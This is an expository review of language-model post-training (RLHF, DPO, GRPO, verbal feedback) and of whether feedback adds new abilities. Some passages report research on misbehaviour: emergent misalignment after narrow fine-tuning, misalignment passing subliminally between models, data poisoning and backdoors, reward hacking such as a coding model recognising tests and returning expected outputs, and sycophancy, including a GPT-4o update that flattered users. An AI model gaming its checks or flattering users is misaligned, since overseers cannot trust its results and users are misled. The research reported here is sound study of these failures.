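All these methods rely on being able to tell from a document whether it will do harm. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) cites evidence that even benign-looking examples can weaken a model's safety training. Two other lines of research show that an example's content may reveal little about its effect on a model.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow fault changes its behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The same kind of code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A filter that examined only the code would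 treat the two datasets alike. In a study by Tice and colleagues, pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

The other, stranger effect is subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't follow a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the lists contained only numbers. Misalignment passed between models in the same way.

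The preference mostly failed to transfer when the two models came from different base models, so the numbers probably don't contain a hidden message that any reader could decode. Training a copy to imitate the first model's output, whatever the subject, moves its parameters towards the first model's, and this transfers the preference too. The risk is smaller in pretraining, where a new model starts from random parameters unrelated to those of the models that wrote its synthetic text, than when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. In the second case, checking how the other version behaves is a better safeguard than reading what it wrote.

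## How a model learns from people's preferences and other feedback

The choice of training text affects what a base model knows and how it tends to behave, but the model needs post-training to answer questions reliably. The basic method comes from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes how it works. People first write example answers for the model to imitate. They then compare answers that the model has written, and the model is trained to produce the kind people prefer.

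### Example answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their skill at spotting harmful text. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on their answers to about 13,000 prompts, using the ordinary next-token loss, and made 16 passes over this small dataset. After the first pass, the loss on answers held back from training got worse, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving, so a low loss is a poor guide to how useful people find the answers.

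The contractors wrote most of these prompts themselves, basing some on uses that customers had described when applying for access. The rest came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. For comparison, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tests into instructions. Those models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such tests mostly involve classifying text or answering short questions, which made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted. The prompts used to compare the models came from customers, which favoured the smaller dataset because it was partly modelled on their requests, but the purpose of collecting examples this way is to match real use closely.

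Example answers don't show the model what is wrong with its own answers, and a good answer takes much longer to write than to recognise.

### From comparisons to scores

The contractors therefore also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produces a single number, the score *r*, for any answer. A formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

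P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, here the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. An update moves the two scores slightly further apart if the rater chose A, and closer together if the rater chose B, when the slope of the loss is nearly three times as steep.

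Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 per cent. The formula puts every answer on one scale, so if half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the reward model can't represent both groups and learns something in between.

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by raters whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of choices by other raters. The reward models therefore predicted a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater would have.

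### Training towards a high score

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Training then makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is higher than expected, and less probable if it is lower. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO, in which another network, the value model, estimates the expected score.

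The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from examples. For each answer, training maximises

reward − β × ln( probability under the new model / probability under the starting model )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer that scores 2.0 has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or 0.30, which leaves 1.70. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one model has drifted from another.

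People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included sample answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Raters who had taken no part in the training had similar preferences, although they came from the same agencies as those who had.

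These results measure which answers people prefer, so they don't show that the small model knew more than GPT-3. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the team mostly prevented these drops by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates.

### Doing without a reward model

RLHF is complicated, because it requires a separate reward model and constant generation of new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, usually called DPO, that trains the model on the comparisons themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any given reward *r*, the model that maximises the RLHF objective gives answer *y* the probability

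p_best(y) = p_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β × ln( p_best(y) / p_start(y) ) + β × ln Z

Z is impossible to compute in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. If *w* is the answer the rater preferred and *l* is the other one, the loss is

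loss = −ln σ( β × ln(p(w) / p_start(w)) − β × ln(p(l) / p_start(l)) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

In the paper's experiments, DPO worked about as well as RLHF or better, with almost no adjustment of settings. But in basic DPO, the model learns only from a fixed set of answer pairs, which other models may have written, and gets no feedback on new answers of its own. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the other answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

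### Judgements by models and checks by programs

People can compare only a limited number of answers, and reading harmful ones is unpleasant. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a model use them to criticise and revise answers and to judge which of two answers was less harmful. A reward model then learned from these judgements, without any human labels about harm. Developers who want different behaviour can edit the list instead of collecting new labels. However, the judging model's biases can affect every comparison.

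For mathematics or code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and the check can replace the reward model. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Most descriptions of it use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question and each one is judged against the rest of the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

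advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

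GRPO saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need PPO's value model, which is often another copy of the language model. But it usually needs far more answers per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. With GRPO, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on school arithmetic problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on competition mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether such gains reflect new ability.

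Developers now combine these methods, as the Olmo team did for its reasoning model. They also use far more data than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, whose examples and comparisons covered fewer than 50,000 prompts.

### How much information the feedback carries

Suppose a user asks when the ferry leaves on Sunday and the model answers "noon", which is wrong because there is no Sunday service. A written example supplies the right token at every position of a good answer. A comparison or an automatic check provides one bit at most for the whole answer, and often much less. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, checking one attempt provides on average

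bits = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, but about 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, because the result is nearly certain in advance.

A written critique, such as "the ferry doesn't run on Sundays", is quicker to produce than a full answer and identifies the mistake. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues' survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of the critique they keep, from the full text down to a single score. Models can also use critiques without training, by revising an answer, but this fixes only that answer because the parameters don't change. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent attempts to combine critiques with scores during training.

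Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of using written critiques to train a model with 8 billion parameters. In both, the model answered, received a critique from a much larger model and tried again. One method trained the model to produce the corrected answer straight from the question. The other rewarded both attempts and trained the model to predict the critique. The table gives accuracy on first attempts, with no critique available.

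| Test | Before training | GRPO, rewards only | Learning the corrected answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about who is lying | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, mixed competition problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024, harder competition problems | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains were large on the puzzles but small on mathematics. When the team replaced the critiques with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, the first method did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner, and some of the benefit may have come from the critic's own knowledge. A developer training the largest model available has no bigger model to supply critiques. Self-criticism is a limited substitute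 because, as Tayal and colleagues note, a model can't point out an error that comes from a gap in its own knowledge.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is an imperfect copy of people's judgement, and a model that trains against it long enough will find answers that it overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured this with a "gold" reward model that stood in for people. Its judgements trained smaller reward models, and the team then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was approximately

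gain in gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it trained on. By this formula, the gain is largest at about 37 per cent of the distance at which it disappears.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

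Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward while doing worse at the real task. Automatic checks reduce the risk but don't remove it. For instance, a coding model could pass tests by recognising them and returning the expected outputs. Most tasks have no exact check, so developers use written marking schemes or another model as the judge. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that a judge's agreement with the truth falls sharply once the reward can no longer be checked mechanically. It also describes systems in which one model attacks a checker and another repairs it.

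Researchers usually detect reward hacking from later tests, because they don't know the true reward for each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this by having models with 4 billion parameters explain the decisions of small rule-based programs, so that software could check every step of an explanation exactly. The experimenters then damaged the checker in seven ways. Training with one damaged checker, which gave credit too easily, led to a lower true reward than training with the exact checker in every repeated run. The models exploited a second generous checker even more. When only the final answer was checked, nearly all the answers soon got the same reward, which left the models little to learn from. The experiments used small models on one task, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

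### Sycophancy

People like others to agree with them, so training on their preferences can reward agreement over accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to match users' beliefs across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

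OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Preference learning isn't the only cause of sycophancy, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models, from base model to finished assistant. They separately measured the right answer's initial lead over the wrong answer the user suggests and how much the user's claim changed that lead. The lead is the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's. If these probabilities are 0.8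 and 0.1, the lead is ln(8), or 2.1. If the claim "I think the answer is B" changes them to 0.5 and 0.3, the lead falls by 1.6, to 0.5. The model's answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers would miss the effect.

By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. That habit must come from pretraining, and it is often sensible. But when the user merely objected to an answer, base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as weakly held ones, so they were complying with the user more than weighing evidence.

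Some of the post-trained versions had learned only from example answers, so this second habit can begin before any training on preferences. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions. Base models also have little practice at defending an answer in conversation. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) raises the wider problem that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways without testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

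### Who the raters are and what they reward

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligned the model mostly with the preferences of their contractors and researchers. Other datasets draw on very different people. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), paid crowdworkers talked to a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each step. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers acknowledge that the second approach explores bad behaviour thoroughly but probably isn't ideal for teaching good behaviour.

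Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, collects votes from visitors to a public website. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a sample of 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 people. The prompts were in more than 121 languages, though 55 per cent were in English.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed which qualities are favoured in seven preference datasets. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small network to describe the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for the answer's length. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

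| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations on contested subjects | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
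| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or an informal tone | +7 |

These features predicted votes better than chance, by about two-thirds of the margin a full reward model achieved. Preferences also differ between the datasets. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it with Anthropic's crowdworkers, so a developer who mixes the datasets may be training on conflicting preferences.

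Some preferences could also mislead a reward model. The penalty for sustainability seems to arise because the subject was irrelevant to most of the prompts, and three-quarters of those raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability. Similarly, crowdworkers who dislike evasive answers may teach a model never to admit doubt. The analysis finds correlations, so it can't prove that a feature caused a vote, but a reward model can learn from a correlation just as well.

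### More comparisons or better ones

Adding more comparisons of the same kind has quickly diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model, the average improvement can't exceed

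σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. If *p* is 1 and K is large, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 10 per cent. If *p* is 0.001, it rises by 25 per cent. If K is the smaller term, additional comparisons don't raise it at all.

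The team tested the pattern on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the comparisons in place of people. The results closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, even when the team added random errors to the judgements. The experiment used randomly paired answers, so it doesn't show how much a developer could gain by choosing pairs carefully. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, compared answers from newly trained models roughly every week, which kept the comparisons close to what the current model was writing.

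Better labels can help too, even when only a few are changed. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) found ambiguous choices and plain errors even in comparisons by professional raters. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena's votes, and it picked the safest of four answers only 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they reversed the votes in up to 1,000 comparisons where people had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, accuracy on safety rose to 46.2 per cent, with no clear loss on other subjects.

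They tested only the reward model and didn't train an assistant with it. The visitors probably did prefer the answers they chose, so the reversed votes weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. Correcting them replaced the visitors' preferences with the developer's view of what an assistant should do.

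## Whether feedback teaches new abilities or brings out old ones

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's model better at school arithmetic. The training may have taught the model some arithmetic, or it may have made the model more reliable at using what it already knew. If feedback only brings out existing abilities, it can't make up for examples of a skill that a filter removed from the pretraining text.

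### How little it takes to adapt a model

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the view that post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in their 2023 paper "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment". They argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use with people. In their experiments, fine-tuning a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen example answers was enough to make it good at following instructions.

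Other researchers have adapted models by changing less than 1 per cent of the parameters, or with a prompt alone. To compare these approaches, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* defines a single measure:

task complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, using the pretrained model

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a compact set of parameter changes. These count towards its length, but the model and standard software libraries don't.

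The experiments used Olmo 3 and a smaller open model, SmolLM3, from before mid-training. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. With the same methods, the smaller Olmo 3 model reached 67.6 per cent after pretraining, but only 1.1 per cent when its parameters were still random.

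Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The smaller pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best arithmetic score, whereas lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the reduction.

The measured lengths are upper limits because there may always be a shorter program, and finding one would strengthen the hypothesis. But a short program can add an ability. The quadratic formula fits in a few dozen characters, and a pupil who learns it can solve equations she couldn't before. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program.

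### Giving the base model more attempts

When a program can check the answers, there is a more direct test: let the base model try each problem many times and see whether it ever succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

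1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If its success rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 12 per cent.

Training can raise first-attempt accuracy while lowering the score for many attempts, as this invented example with two problems shows.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
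|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 86% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR). The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. When the team trained a model itself, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

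A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially if it makes many attempts. To check for this, the team read the solutions to the arithmetic problems that each model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. The results were similar for code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

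The team also tested distillation, in which a model is trained on written reasoning from a stronger model. The distilled model did clearly better than its base model even when both had many attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, which makes the RLVR result more convincing.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But it solved them 23.5 per cent of the time on average, so these problems were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

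Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation of why the base models catch up. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of solution methods. Training changes the probability of each method according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(τ × f)

where *f* is the method's average success rate over all problems and τ measures how long training has lasted. The generally successful methods crowd out the rest. If each method is the only way to solve some of the problems, any rise in first-attempt accuracy must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

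The proof can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that training never creates a new method. It also assumes that every method solves at least one problem, but a real base model probably makes many attempts with methods that solve none. Training could shift probability away from those methods without making the model less likely to solve any problem.

### A few decisions in each answer

RLVR seems to change only a small part of what a model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter base model, raising first-attempt accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model answer the problems again, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the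 gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent.

This supports the view that most of the ability was already there, but the team couldn't bring it out with simple rules. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, yet forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy to 4.5 per cent. A sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability gave no consistent gain on these problems either. Training had therefore taught the model something about which choice to make at each point, even if the base model could write nearly everything else.

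When given 256 attempts, the combination of the two models also solved more problems (67.5 per cent) than the base model or the trained model alone (both about 61.5 per cent). Its lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that this proves reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning.

### Where more examples keep helping

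The evidence from LIMA came mostly from chat, where a better style can look like a better answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from three families on tasks that have objective tests, including mathematics, code and questions that take several steps. Accuracy rose with the number of examples according to a power law:

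accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8.

After about 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format, but their reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. The content of the examples mattered too. A model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7 per cent of GSM8K problems, while the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 arithmetic problems solved 46.5 per cent. Even so, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4 per cent of comparisons. A judge that rewards style can therefore make too little post-training seem sufficient.

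These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance. They don't show that the model lacked the ability before, because a model may need thousands of examples to consistently use an ability it already has. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* allows for this by measuring how long a program must be to reach each score. For the larger Olmo 3 model, even the longest programs barely improved on 78.4 per cent, so reaching a much higher score may take far more information.

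### Learning to combine skills

A model that has two skills may still be unable to use one after the other, so learning to combine them would be a new ability. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models given ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 69.4 per cent compared with 40.3 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78.4 per cent compared with 58.5 per cent for one with 30 billion.

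Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than the training puzzles had and use arrangements of operations they hadn't practised, though some arrangements remained hard for them.

Practising the skills separately is much less effective. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that did well on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together, which the training had deliberately left out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practising combined tasks improves the separate skills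 too.

Even practice on combined problems can fail if the model has never seen an example. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the model had first been fine-tuned on some two-part examples. This conflicts with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. One possible reason for the difference is that a model gets almost no reward to learn from if it almost never succeeds.

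Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated this problem by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time made no progress for 40 updates, then learned to produce it reliably. Another that produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time never learned. But the team concludes that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows if the model gets partial credit for coming closer to the target. What reinforcement learning can teach therefore depends on the reward as well as the base model. Partial credit is easy to give when the experimenter knows the exact target, but much harder to give for an unsolved problem.

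Search tools might also widen what training can teach, because a model can use the result of one search to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on 100 questions that needed two linked searches. After reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters solved five questions that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, but failed one that the base model had solved.

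The team calls this a real expansion of ability, but the evidence is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time. A base model that solves a question 1 per cent of the time would also miss it in all 64 attempts more than half the time. The comparison with fine-tuning on expert examples gives stronger evidence. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the other missed. Both had trained on the same 200 problems.

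### A study that controlled every stage

Nobody knows everything that a large model learned in pretraining, so it's hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic stories. Each story required a known number of operations, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was right. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of stories with two to ten operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 200,000 stories of a chosen difficulty.

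On stories within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved first attempts but not pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Training on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, did improve pass@128, both on stories of that length and on longer ones, with up to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on stories that were too easy or too hard didn't have the same effect.

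In a second experiment, the models learned to solve story problems of all lengths in one setting, such as a zoo, but during pretraining they saw only the simplest problems in another, such as a school. The team then trained them on both settings with reinforcement learning. The models could transfer their skill to the second setting, even to problems with 20 operations, when it made up 1 per cent of the pretraining text, but not when it made up 0.1 per cent or less.

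The team also split a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using stories with 11 to 14 operations for both. Mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy on stories of that length. More reinforcement learning worked better on longer stories, but combining it with mid-training still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest ones.

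These results suggest that both sides may be right about different kinds of problems. Standard mathematics and programming problems are common in pretraining text, so feedback on them mostly makes a model more reliable. Feedback can teach a model more on less familiar problems, provided that the model occasionally solves them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue point to ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time and reported large gains on artificial reasoning tasks where the base models were weak.

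Because the team controlled all the training text, the experiments give good evidence about cause, but a developer can't use them to work out where the limits are for a large model. One per cent of the small model's pretraining text was about 100 million tokens, but 1 per cent of the smaller Olmo 3 model's would be 59 billion. The experiments don't show whether the share or the number of examples matters. For planted backdoors, it was mainly the number. Legal and scientific work is also harder to break down into a few known operations than the stories are. A large model may have related skills that make up for missing examples.

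### Facts and skills

Rewards are a poor way to teach arbitrary facts. Suppose a model must give the birthday of an invented person, with 67,200 possible dates, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. If it guesses eight times with no information, the chance that any guess is right is about one in 8,400. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. With a skill such as arithmetic, the model can often reach the answer by combining steps it already knows.

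Fine-tuning on example answers can teach facts, because the examples state them. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They asked direct questions, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and two-step questions, such as who that artist's father is. They had first fine-tuned one version of the model to reason in steps, using only older information. The table gives accuracy on the two-step questions.

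| Model | Before learning about the events | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Model first trained to reason | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Accuracy on the direct questions also rose sharply, but the models had trained on those questions and their answers. Accuracy on the two-step questions is better evidence that a model can use a new fact.

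The team concludes that training in reasoning helps a model learn and use new facts, but the table supports only part of this. Fine-tuning on the events raised accuracy by similar amounts, 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-trained model. When the event was in the prompt, the gains were 22 and 44 points respectively, so the reasoning training clearly helped the model use facts that it could read. Continuing to pretrain the base model on plain descriptions of the events barely helped, and its accuracy on the two-step questions was 16 per cent.

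Teaching a model new facts this way can also make it invent others. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues raised this concern in their 2024 paper *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Raghavendra and colleagues found that their models still often misremembered the events after training on them. Training in reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can also erase old ones.

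### What would settle it

Whether feedback teaches new abilities depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. The model could sometimes do each step before training, but it can complete the task in practice only afterwards. Feedback that only makes old skills more reliable could therefore greatly extend what a model can do on long tasks.

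They would also need far more attempts from the base model. If a model fails *n* times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After 64 failures, the rate could still be almost 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures.

A convincing experiment could start from an open model such as Olmo 3, whose training text is public. Researchers would write a program that generates problems combining familiar skills in ways that a search of the text doesn't find. They would measure the base model's success rate over tens of thousands of attempts, both with a plain prompt and with a few worked examples. Then they would run reinforcement learning several times from different random starting points and test the resulting models on problems held back from training.

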